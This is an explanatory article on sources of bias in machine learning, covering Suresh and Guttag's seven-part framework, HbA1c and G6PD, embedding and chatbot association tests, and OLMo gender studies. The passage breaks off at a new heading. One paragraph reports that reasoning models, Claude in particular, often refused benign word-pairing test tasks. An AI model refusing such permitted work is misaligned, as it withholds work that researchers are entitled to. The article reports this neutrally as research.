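# Historical, representation and measurement bias in machine learning, and how audits detect them

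## How machine-learning systems are built and where bias enters

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. To predict who will repay a loan, for example, a bank can give the algorithm records of past borrowers. The algorithm then produces a model, which is a function that takes a new applicant's details and returns a prediction. Such models are also used to screen job applicants, price insurance and, when the examples are text, run chatbots. Their accuracy or outcomes can differ between groups of people, which is usually called bias. The term covers several faults with separate causes, and fixing one can leave another unchanged.

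Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector and finds that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds photographs of women until the data include as many women as men, and the detector improves. Her co-worker is training a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model seldom picks women, so he also adds many more women to his data, but the results don't change. Adding women helped the smile detector because its dataset had too few of them, but it didn't help the hiring model because the ratings marked women down, including the women he added. The later version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag (2021), *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, keeps the hiring model but replaces the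 smile detector with a heart-attack detector trained on too few heart attacks in women.

### From a population to a decision

An imaginary loan-approval model from Suresh and Guttag shows where the two faults enter. The team first chooses a target population, such as everyone in the state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. It cannot gather records on all of them, so it draws a sample. For each person in the sample, it records features, the facts the model will use to predict (income, occupation, debts, number of credit cards), and a label, the answer the model should learn to give (whether the person paid back an earlier loan). A bank knows about repayment only for people who have had a loan, so even before training starts, a sample with repayment labels leaves out everyone whom earlier lenders turned away.

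Next the team cleans the records. It estimates missing credit histories, merges detailed job titles into broad ones such as "physician", and rescales income to run from 0 to 1. It also splits the data. Of 1,000 people, 600 might go into a training set, 100 into a validation set for comparing candidate models, and 300 into a test set that the team doesn't use until the end.

The training algorithm adjusts the model f to make the average of J(f(x), y) over the training records as small as it can, where x is a person's features, y is the label and J, the loss, is the penalty for a wrong answer. The formula doesn't take account of groups or of anything outside the records. The team then measures the finished model on the test set, and often on a benchmark, a public dataset that many teams use to compare results. Somebody has to decide which errors count, because applicants mind being refused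 a loan they would have repaid, while lenders mind the loans that go bad.

The model usually produces a score. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes this prediction from the decision rule that turns it into a yes or a no, which at its simplest is a cut-off. Two banks using the same model with different cut-offs could refuse different people. A loan officer may also overrule the score, and the people who apply once the system is running may differ from those in the sample.

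### Seven sources of bias

The 2019 preprint listed six sources of harm, ordered by the step at which each arises, and the 2021 version added a seventh, learning bias. Historical bias can arise even when the data record the world accurately, because the model learns a pattern that its makers do not want to pass on. For example, software that learns word meanings from news text may tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men. Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples of some part of the population for the model to work well on it. This can happen even when the sample matches the population. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults in both the population and a medical dataset, the model has little to learn from about them. Measurement bias comes from proxies, the recorded variables that stand in for things nobody can observe directly. Arrest is a proxy for crime, but the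 same conduct produces more arrests where police patrol more heavily.

The remaining four biases arise after the data have been collected. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same inputs mean different things. Learning bias arises when training choices, such as what to optimise, widen performance gaps between groups. Evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark does not resemble the people on whom the system will be used, so failures go unnoticed. Deployment bias is harm from using a system for a task or in a way that it was not built and tested for. Suresh and Guttag give the example of courts that take a score meant to predict reoffending and use it to help set the length of a sentence.

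### Why more data cannot repair a bad label

Suresh and Guttag also write the life cycle as a chain of functions. Let X and Y be the things the team would like to know about everyone in the population, such as a candidate's real experience and real ability. Sampling, s, picks out the people who end up in the dataset. Measurement then replaces X and Y with what the records hold: r turns the true features into recorded features, X′, and t turns the true answer into a recorded label, Y′. The algorithm learns f, which predicts Y′ from X′. Finally h takes the model's output, together with whatever else the decision-maker knows, and produces the decision. (Baumann uses the letter r for the decision rule, so the symbols do not carry over from one author to the other.)

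Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply in the hiring example are qualified. Raters approve 80% of the qualified men but only 50% of the qualified women, and 10% of unqualified people of either sex. They therefore label 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of men "suitable", but only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of women. With 200 women in the data, the rate that the model learns for women will usually be within about six percentage points of 30%. With 20,000, it will usually be within about 0.6 of a point. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it stays close to the wrong figure because sampling affects only how many people pass through t, and t has the same bias against women at any sample size.

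The smile detector had sound labels, so it needed only a better sampling function, s. Suresh and Guttag observe that repairing s assumes the measurement functions, r and t, are already acceptable. Conversely, if the fault lies in s, choosing new labels or a new objective is likely to miss it.

In 2019 Suresh and Guttag thought that changing s would probably do nothing for historical bias either, but in the 2021 version of their paper they allowed that a team might deliberately sample some people more heavily to produce a dataset that differs from the world. One could try this on the hiring data by discarding women with bad ratings until 45% of those left have good ones, which would equalise the rates. But the qualified women whom the raters rejected would either still have the wrong label or be missing from the data, and the model would be no better at recognising women like them. Fixing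 this requires changing t, for instance by replacing the ratings with some record of how people performed in the job. Suresh and Guttag decline to print a table matching each fault to its remedy, because it would suggest that a complete set of remedies exists.

### Aggregation bias: one formula for different bodies

Aggregation bias can persist even when every group is well represented. It arises when the relation between features and label, p(Y′|X′), differs between groups but the model uses a single function f for all of them. That function may fit the largest group well and the others poorly, or fit no group well.

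The 2019 preprint illustrates this with HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached, and its level reflects a person's blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Since 2011, a reading of 6.5% or more has counted as type 2 diabetes and one of 5.7% or more as prediabetes, according to *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*. Suresh and Guttag pointed out that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for predicting diabetes complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group.

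Later work explains part of that. Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, examined the genes and health records of about 510,000 people in Britain. A shortage of the enzyme G6PD shortens the life of red blood cells, which lowers HbA1c at any given level of glucose. Men with gene variants that cause the shortage had HbA1c readings 0.9 percentage points lower on average than other men, with almost no difference in glucose. About 1 in 7 Black men in Britain carry such a variant, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men.

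The researchers then entered data for two simulated Black men, both 40 years old with identical risk factors, into the formula that many English family doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes. Without a blood test, the formula gave both men a risk of 48.6%. Adding an HbA1c typical of men without the variant (6.2%) raised the estimate to 71%, while adding one typical of carriers (5.6%) lowered it to 30%. Both HbA1c values were averages among men who later developed diabetes, so the lower estimate was falsely reassuring. Diagnosis was similarly delayed in real patients, with male carriers on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than other men. That estimate is based on few carriers, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 7.7 years.

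Fitting a separate model for each ethnic group could make the problem worse in this case. Martin and colleagues note that HbA1c can overstate glucose in people from non-white groups who do not have the deficiency. A correction for Black patients as a whole would therefore lower everyone's readings, including those of carriers, which are already too low. The model would need to distinguish people with and without the deficiency within each ethnic group, but fewer than 1 in 50 men with the deficiency have a recorded diagnosis. Removing ethnicity from the data does not help either, because the same f still applies to everybody. Suresh and Guttag favour methods that let some of the model's parameters vary by group and keep the rest common to all, but a team can use them only if it knows which groups to distinguish.

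### Learning bias: what the objective gives up

Suresh and Guttag open their 2021 paper by arguing that it is incomplete to say machine-learning systems misbehave when their "data is biased". Their clearest reason is learning bias, where two teams can start from the same data and end up with different gaps between groups.

If 90% of the records in a training set come from one group and 10% from another, an algorithm that minimises average error will favour a change that raises accuracy by one point for the larger group and lowers it by eight points for the smaller group, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8. An objective that gave the two groups equal weight would rule out the same change. The data do not determine which objective is right, so a person chooses one, often by keeping the software's default.

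Training goals unrelated to fairness can have a similar effect. Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. Suresh and Guttag cite 2019 work by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who found that this protection weakens the influence of underrepresented data in particular, and that accuracy on those data falls. Sara Hooker and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020 when they pruned models, deleting parts of them to make them smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. A model with less capacity stays accurate on common cases but becomes less accurate on rare ones. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that a more balanced sample would reduce both effects, so learning bias and representation bias are hard to separate in practice. With learning bias, the accuracy gap changes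 when the training method changes, even if the data stay the same.

### How a chatbot differs

Building a chatbot involves the same steps, some of them repeated several times. It begins with text from the web, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one release from late 2025, English made up 42.08% of the content and Russian, the next most common language, 6.48%. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), which gives those figures, infers that much of the training text for the best-known chatbots comes from the United States. This is a reasonable guess, but language is only a rough guide to country, and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose their mixture of training text. Developers also filter the crawl, discarding duplicates, spam and pages that an automatic quality score ranks low. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is a second round of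 sampling, and it makes the kinds of writing that score poorly scarcer in the remaining text.

The next step is pretraining, which *The Gold in Bias* (2026) treats as the defining step for generative systems. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. No one has to label anything, because the correct answer is already in the text, so the rating problem that the hiring engineer could not solve barely arises. Historical and representation bias are more likely at this stage, because the model learns what people wrote, in the proportions in which the developer collected it.

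Human judgement enters during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they ask people, or other models, which of two answers is better, and use these preferences to train either the assistant directly or a reward model, whose scores guide further training. Many developers also train the model on problems whose answers a program can check. Each preference is a label, as open to error as a recruiter's rating. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* adds that the norms behind such judgements are often North American.

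Some recent measurements suggest that post-training can add to the bias a model picks up from web text. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks Olmo 3 7B, a small open model whose developer releases a copy from each stage of training. On the paper's measure, the share of bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after practice on checkable problems. About two-thirds of the final figure thus appeared after pretraining. The part that the paper calls deep stayed near its pretrained level of 9.8%, and most of the growth was in the part it calls shallow. These results cover one small model on one measure and may not hold for large commercial chatbots, but they show that an auditor who examines only the web text may miss most of the bias.

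After release, the chatbot, unlike the loan model, may look up documents, keep a memory of its user, and use tools to send messages or make purchases. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe two further ways for bias to enter here. One is retrieval. Search tools favour well-documented material in major languages, so a question about a benefit scheme asked in Santali, a language of eastern India, may get an answer drawn from an English circular, or no answer. The other is memory. An assistant that once infers that a person is "likely low income" can carry the guess into every later conversation, where it works like a recorded feature even though nobody recorded it. They infer the memory problem from how such systems work and do not measure how often it happens.

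### Other ways of dividing the subject

Suresh and Guttag's seven sources are one scheme among several. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, proposed an influential earlier one with three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, and is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Technical bias comes from the limits of computers and from forcing human matters into formal terms. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the surrounding society change, and it has no single match in Suresh and Guttag's list. They would call it representation bias if a new kind of user arrives, since the data no longer reflect the people using the system, and deployment bias if an old system is given a new job. The 1996 scheme groups together the faults that come with time, but it doesn't separate bad proxies from bad training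 choices, since it counts both as technical bias.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for NIST, the US standards agency, divides bias into systemic, statistical and human. It groups measurement, representation and evaluation bias together under statistical bias, which blurs the distinction the second engineer got wrong. It puts errors of human thinking in their own category, which includes anchoring on a first impression and complacency about a machine's answer. Suresh and Guttag split these errors between categories, counting a rater's prejudice as measurement bias and a judge's excessive trust in a score as deployment bias. The NIST scheme seems better suited to asking who in an organisation should have acted differently, and Suresh and Guttag's to choosing a repair.

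These categories can overlap. HbA1c can be classed as aggregation bias, because a single formula is used for all patients, or as measurement bias, because it is a proxy for glucose that reads low in some of them. Darapaneni and colleagues say they follow Suresh and Guttag, but they omit evaluation bias and treat labelling and feedback (a system's outputs becoming its later training data) as separate categories.

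### Two kinds of harm

All these schemes sort bias by its origin, but its effects on people can also be classified. Suresh and Guttag, following Solon Barocas and colleagues, distinguish harms of allocation, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource, from harms of portrayal, in which it demeans or stereotypes a group. (The latter are usually called representational harms, a term easily confused with representation bias.) Their example is a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisements spread a stereotype, which is a harm of portrayal, and if a lender refuses a loan because of them, that is also a harm of allocation.

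Harms of allocation and harms of representation call for different tests. Most mathematical definitions of fairness fit allocation well because they assume a decision, such as whether someone gets a loan or a place on a shortlist. They compare how often each group gets the loan or place, or how often the system errs for each group. When a chatbot writes every nurse as a woman, there is no such decision to measure, so a tester has to choose something else to count and say what the right count would be.

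### What an audit is

An audit is a systematic test of a dataset, a model or a decision process against a stated standard. The standard might be that a face classifier errs equally often on women and men, or that a hiring tool gives identical applications the same score regardless of the applicant's name. Without a standard, auditors can measure a difference but can't judge whether it is acceptable. The auditor may be the developer's own staff, a firm hired by the developer or its customer, a regulator, or independent researchers and journalists.

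Auditors differ most in what they have access to. An auditor with the training data can count how many people from each group it includes and compare its labels with an independent measure. One who also has the model can change the data or the objective, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups changes. Most outsiders can see only the system's outputs, so they submit their own test cases and record the results, or collect the system's past decisions.

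A system's outputs can be enough to show a gap in error rates between groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men, as Darapaneni and colleagues report. These tests did not establish the cause, and Suresh and Guttag wrote only that a shortage of darker-skinned women's faces in the training data was the likely explanation. The two engineers were far better placed to find the cause because they could add data and retrain. This worked for her and not for him, and from that they learned which fault each of them had. But even they could not find the true answer, Y, in their data. The hiring data held ratings, and measuring how wrong those ratings were would require finding out how well the candidates could do the work, including those who were never hired.

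## Historical bias: accurate data from an unequal world

With historical bias, a model's results can be unwanted even when its data is right about everyone, unlike the hiring engineer's ratings, which were wrong about some of the women in his data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A search engine that picked 100 pictures at random from a complete, correctly labelled collection of those chief executives would show about five women. Picking more pictures would only bring the share closer to 5%, and checking the labels wouldn't help because they are already correct. Google has nevertheless changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women.

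Suresh and Guttag make the same point about crime. Arrests are a distorted proxy for crime, but even a perfect record of offences could reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. A model that learned from that record could harm the people who live there. They call historical bias a normative concern, meaning that recognising it requires a judgement about how things ought to be.

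### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the image search now shows 15 women in every 100 pictures. Compared with the chief executives of 2018, it shows three times as many women as it should. Compared with the population, it shows about 35 too few. Both calculations are correct, but each uses a different baseline, the figure that the results ought to match. Suresh and Guttag offer no formula for choosing a baseline and would leave the choice to the people with a stake in the results, including those the results might harm.

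Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, traced much of the disagreement over decisions about individuals to two assumptions about how records relate to people. They distinguish the qualities a college wants to base admissions on, such as an applicant's potential (the "construct space"), from what it can record, such as school grades or a survey score for perseverance (the "observed space"). They define an admissions procedure as fair if similar people get similar outcomes: whenever two applicants differ by no more than ε in the qualities that matter, their outcomes differ by no more than ε′. The college can't check this directly because it sees only the records.

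The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the difference between any two people in the records is almost the same as the real difference between them. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities in the construct space, so a gap between them in the records must come from how the records arose. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses stricter versions, in which the records are exactly accurate or the groups exactly identical.

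People who take the records at face value can cite a mathematical argument. Friedler and colleagues show that a procedure working from records can guarantee similar treatment for similar people only if the records are close to the truth. Assuming that they are also allows unequal outcomes where the underlying rates differ. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) pairs this assumption with equal calibration, a standard under which a given score must mean the same chance of the outcome in every group.

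One reason to assume that groups are equal, even when records show a difference, is that the way records are produced can skew them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* uses arrests to show how a model trained on skewed records could lead to longer sentences for one group even if both groups reoffend at the same rate. We usually cannot measure the true rates, so we cannot tell from the records whether the assumption of equality is correct.

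Both assumptions can also be true of the same applicants. Friedler and colleagues ask at what point in a person's life a college should measure intelligence. If one group went to worse schools, its grades at 18 may accurately show who is ready for a course, even though the two groups had the same potential at birth. What you see is then what you get for readiness, and the groups are equal in potential. Historical bias arises in cases like this, where the data record a difference accurately and the objection is to what caused it.

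Baumann's list of disputed systems includes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their employment prospects. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If the scores were accurate forecasts for a labour market that treats these groups worse, an agency could defend them on the grounds that it wanted to spend its money on people who would soon find work. It could also use the same forecasts to give low scorers more help if it wanted to offset disadvantage.

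Amazon's hiring tool is harder to classify. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had scrapped an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made it neutral to particular terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate through others. The résumés recorded accurately who had applied, so this looks like historical bias. But if Amazon's earlier recruiters had also held women to a higher standard, the program was learning from bad labels as well.

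### Association tests

In language, the first step is to find out which associations a model has learned. Early tests used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes for each word from the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For a word w and two sets of words, A and B, the association is:

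s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.30 to a set of male words and 0.22 to a set of female words, its score is 0.08 towards male. To compare two topics, such as career and family, a researcher averages the scores of the words for each topic, subtracts one average from the other and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores.

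Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published this test in 2017. They took word lists from psychology experiments, most of which had measured people's automatic associations, and found the same ten associations in embeddings. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European American names were closer to them than African American names were. Men were closer to career words and women to family words. A year earlier, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

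Caliskan and colleagues also found that the more women worked in an occupation, according to US statistics, the closer its name was to female words. The embeddings were accurate to that extent. The formula compares every score with zero, so it cannot separate accurate associations from false ones. An auditor who uses it has in effect chosen equal association as the baseline.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) collects several other weaknesses of embedding tests from earlier work. The tests' scores may have little to do with how a model performs a task, and attempts to remove bias from an embedding may only move it around within the embedding. Makers of commercial chatbots may also deny outsiders access to the embeddings. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs only a chatbot's answers, which they describe in *Explicitly unbiased large language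 models still form biased associations* (2025). They give the chatbot two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words such as "home" and "work", and ask it to put one of the names next to each word.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the scoring. The tester takes the share of words assigned to the stereotypical name in each of the two categories, adds the two shares and subtracts 1. If Ben gets seven of eight career words and Julia gets six of eight home words, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 0 means no overall stereotype, and a score of 1 means a complete stereotype.

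Bai and colleagues found that models which passed explicit bias tests still made stereotyped pairings, and that these pairings correlated with biased decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, report similar results for ten models, with mean scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations were also more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports a reduction for some biases.

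### Counting the steps before an answer

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) studied what reasoning models do before they answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to Lai's laboratory, the Diversity Science Lab. Lee and Lai started from the Implicit Association Test, which was designed for people. In one version, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. They first use one key for White faces and pleasant words and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with the pairings switched. People are slower on average after the switch, which psychologists take as a sign of an automatic association.

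Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. Lee and Lai measured the length of this text in tokens, the fragments of text a model handles one at a time. In one condition, they told each model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and then gave it a name such as Steve. In the other, they reversed the instruction. They reasoned that a model that has learned to associate men with careers should need more tokens to follow the reversed instruction. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares this to a person who needs time to think about a hard question. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests on five models, using the word lists from Caliskan's study and 20 phrasings of each request.

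OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens for the reversed pairings on nine of the ten tests, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects on eight tests, and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, mostly followed the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the reversed pairings on only three tests, which concerned flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people. On race and gender, it used more tokens for the stereotypical pairings. It often refused these tasks, and its reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test in about 16% of cases. Lee and Lai attribute Claude's opposite pattern to its safety training, although what the models wrote about bias did not readily explain the differences in token use.

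The models also differed in which pairings they refused to make, though Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main results. For o3-mini, 85% of refusals came when it had to make a counter-stereotypical pairing; for Claude, 84% came when it had to make a stereotypical one. An auditor who counted only how often each model refused would miss this difference.

These results show that a learned association can affect how much text a model produces even when it follows the instruction, but not that the association is unfair or false. For example, all five models used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words, and few people would call that a bias against insects. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, disputes the comparison with human thought, arguing that treating a model's intermediate tokens as thinking leads to questionable research. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the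 core assumption behind the world's most widely used test of implicit bias*, describes an analysis of about 109,000 sessions of the human test, which suggests that people's effort to avoid mistakes affects their scores more than automatic prejudice does. It seems safest to treat the token counts as a measure of which instructions conflict with a model's training.

### Comparing the world, the text and the output

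An association test cannot show where an association came from. To trace the source, an auditor can compare real-world facts, the training text and the model's output. The table applies this comparison to a hypothetical occupation in which 40% of workers are women.

| Women in the world | Women in the text | Women in the output | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | The model reproduces an accurate record. Anyone who objects is objecting to historical bias. |
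| 40% | 25% | 25% | The text is distorted and the model reproduces the distortion. |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | The gap arises in training or from the way the tester phrased the request. |
| 40% | 25% | 15% | The text is distorted and training makes the distortion larger. |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | Later training offsets the distortion in the text. |
| 40% | 25% | 60% | Later training more than offsets it. |

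An auditor who compared only the world with the output could not tell the first pattern from the fifth. Even the full comparison shows only a correlation, since a model might match its training text for some other reason. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) found that the period the training text comes from significantly affects a model's bias. Text that shows 25% women may have been accurate when people wrote it, in which case the second pattern is also historical bias, from an earlier period.

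Thaler and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 220 occupations, using US labour statistics to represent the world and Dolma, the public dataset on which the open model OLMo 7B was trained, to represent the text. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned that occupation. They then generated more than three million passages about people in these occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender, and kept the passages that contained words for only one gender.

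Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in Dolma, and women's share was lower in the text than in the workforce for most occupations. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split. The average distance was 0.25 in the text, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35, or 85 to 15, in the output of OLMo 7B before any post-training. This is the fourth pattern in the table, and the model's output was further from an even split than it would have been if the text had recorded the workforce accurately.

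Thaler and colleagues also tested two post-trained versions. The one trained on example answers had an average distance of 0.21, and the one trained further on preferences had 0.25, the same as the original text. But the second version over-represented women in most occupations, while the text under-represented them. The distance is the same for an occupation that is 75% male and one that is 75% female, so it didn't show this reversal. They found it by subtracting the share of women in the text from their share in the output, which keeps the direction of the difference. Women's share rose least in manual jobs, so the association of those jobs with men partly remained.

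The gap between text and the world is easier to judge for age, because people's ages are recorded. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared census data with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but the images and videos showed women as younger than men across occupations. Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) reports that the study also covered nine language models trained on sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Google News.

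According to Nature Asia, the researchers then had ChatGPT generate about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to rate the résumés, it scored older men above the female applicants. Without the census, this might have been mistaken for historical bias, in which a model reproduces a real inequality in women's careers. But the online record was wrong, and an accurate one would have removed the age gap without anyone having to decide what an ideal workforce looks like.

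### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at successive stages of its training. They tested the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the versions produced after training on example answers, then on preferences, and then on checkable problems. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* had found that most of the measured bias in this model appeared after pretraining.

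They asked each version for short life stories of people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The request gave the person's gender in one setting and left it open in the other, where a second model classified the character in each story as male, female or unstated. Each setting produced 9,600 stories. The classifier matched the given gender in 90.5% of the stories where the request had specified one. The baseline was the share of women in each occupation in the 2025 US labour statistics.

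When the request left gender open, post-training made female characters more common. The researchers report this in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after practice on checkable problems. If the base model made half the people in an occupation women, a 3.14-fold increase would change the odds from 1 to 1 to 3.14 to 1, raising the share of women to 3.14 ÷ 4.14, or about 76%. A share of 10% would rise to about 26%.

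The increase over the base model is clear, but the order of the later stages is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage and from 2.14 to 4.62 for the last. The base model also received a differently worded prompt, because it can only continue a text and does not follow instructions. The wording could explain some of the first increase.

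The example answers and instructions used in training do not explain the increase. Gadhia and colleagues counted the gendered words in roughly 2.1 million example answers and their instructions, and found 7.7% more female words than male ones. Female words therefore make up about 52% of the total, far too small a surplus to more than double the odds. Most mentions of the 15 occupations in these data were male, which would work against an increase. For the older OLMo 7B, Thaler and colleagues found a possible cause in the preference data, where the preferred answers were more balanced between men and women than the rejected ones. Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the preference data for OLMo 3, so the cause remains unknown.

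Post-training also affected stories whose requests stated the gender. Stories about men became more varied in content at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the first stage and not statistically significant after the later two. The base model had written slightly more varied stories about women, and post-training more than closed that gap. Stories about both became less flattering, though by less for women. The gap between teachers and mechanics in how favourably the stories portrayed them was about ten times the base model's gap between women and men.

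### More women, in the same order

Women made up a larger share of OLMo 3's characters than of actual workers in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the excess grew at each stage. Even before post-training, the base model's share of female characters exceeded the labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. The base version of OLMo 7B had erred in the opposite direction, so the error can reverse even between models from the same developer, though the two studies also used different prompts.

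The stereotypes persisted despite the increase. In the separate rates for each occupation, male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters. Across all four versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times those for an artist, compared with 0.14 times for a programmer and 0.006 times for a carpenter. If half of the artists were women, these figures would make 89% of secretaries women, 12% of programmers and fewer than 1% of carpenters. The odds ratios cannot show on their own that the order of occupations persisted, because the statistical model multiplies every occupation's odds by the same factor at each stage.

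Other studies have also found overshoot. Gadhia and colleagues cite 2024 work in which commercial models ranking résumés consistently favoured women in several industries, and a 2025 thesis that found female characters were overrepresented relative to Swiss labour statistics. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes 2024 experiments in which GPT models consistently attributed masculine-sounding phrases to female writers. But post-training does not always cause overshoot. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning reduced stereotyped differences in how ChatGPT answers men and women.

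Whether the change in OLMo 3 is an improvement depends on the baseline and the occupation. With an odds ratio of 3.14, a job with 12% female characters would move to 30%, closer to an even split, while one with 88% would move to 96%, further from it. The average over both jobs would rise from 50% to 63%, which would not show this difference. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics as a reference point but say models need not match them.

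## Representation bias: who is missing from the data

Some groups hardly appear in training data. A model then has few examples of them to learn from, so its predictions for those people can be unreliable even if every record about them is accurate. By contrast, OLMo's training text mentions women and men often enough that researchers could compare women's share of each occupation with labour statistics.

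Suresh and Guttag compare two distributions. P is the true distribution of the people, images or texts that matter, and P̂ is their distribution in the training data. A divergence, D(P̂‖P), measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. Statisticians call a mismatch selection bias, which can occur without representation bias. If a survey of a town that is 60% women interviews 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it has selection bias but still includes plenty of both. Representation bias can also occur without selection bias. If pregnant people make up 5% of both a population and a medical dataset, the proportions match, but the dataset may still include too few pregnant people.

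### A faithful sample and a 5% minority

Suppose a team picks 10,000 people at random to test a model, and 500 of them belong to a minority that makes up 5% of the population. The model is wrong about 10% of the people in each group. By chance, the error rates that the team measures will differ a little from 10%. In about 95 of every 100 such tests, a measured rate will fall within this margin of the true one:

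margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true error rate and n is the number of people tested. The margin is about 0.6 percentage points for the 9,500 people in the majority and about 2.6 points for the 500 in the minority. If the model's true error rate for the minority were 12%, the team could easily miss the difference.

The margin of error depends on how many members of a group the team tests, whatever the group's share of the population. To reduce the minority's margin to 0.6 points, the team would need to test 9,500 of its members, which would require a random sample of 190,000 people. Deliberately recruiting extra members of the minority would cost less. The margin is wider for subgroups. If half of the 500 minority members are women, the margin for minority women is 3.7 points.

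Small samples also harm training, because a model can learn how a symptom relates to a disease much more precisely from 9,500 patients than from 500.

### How people go missing

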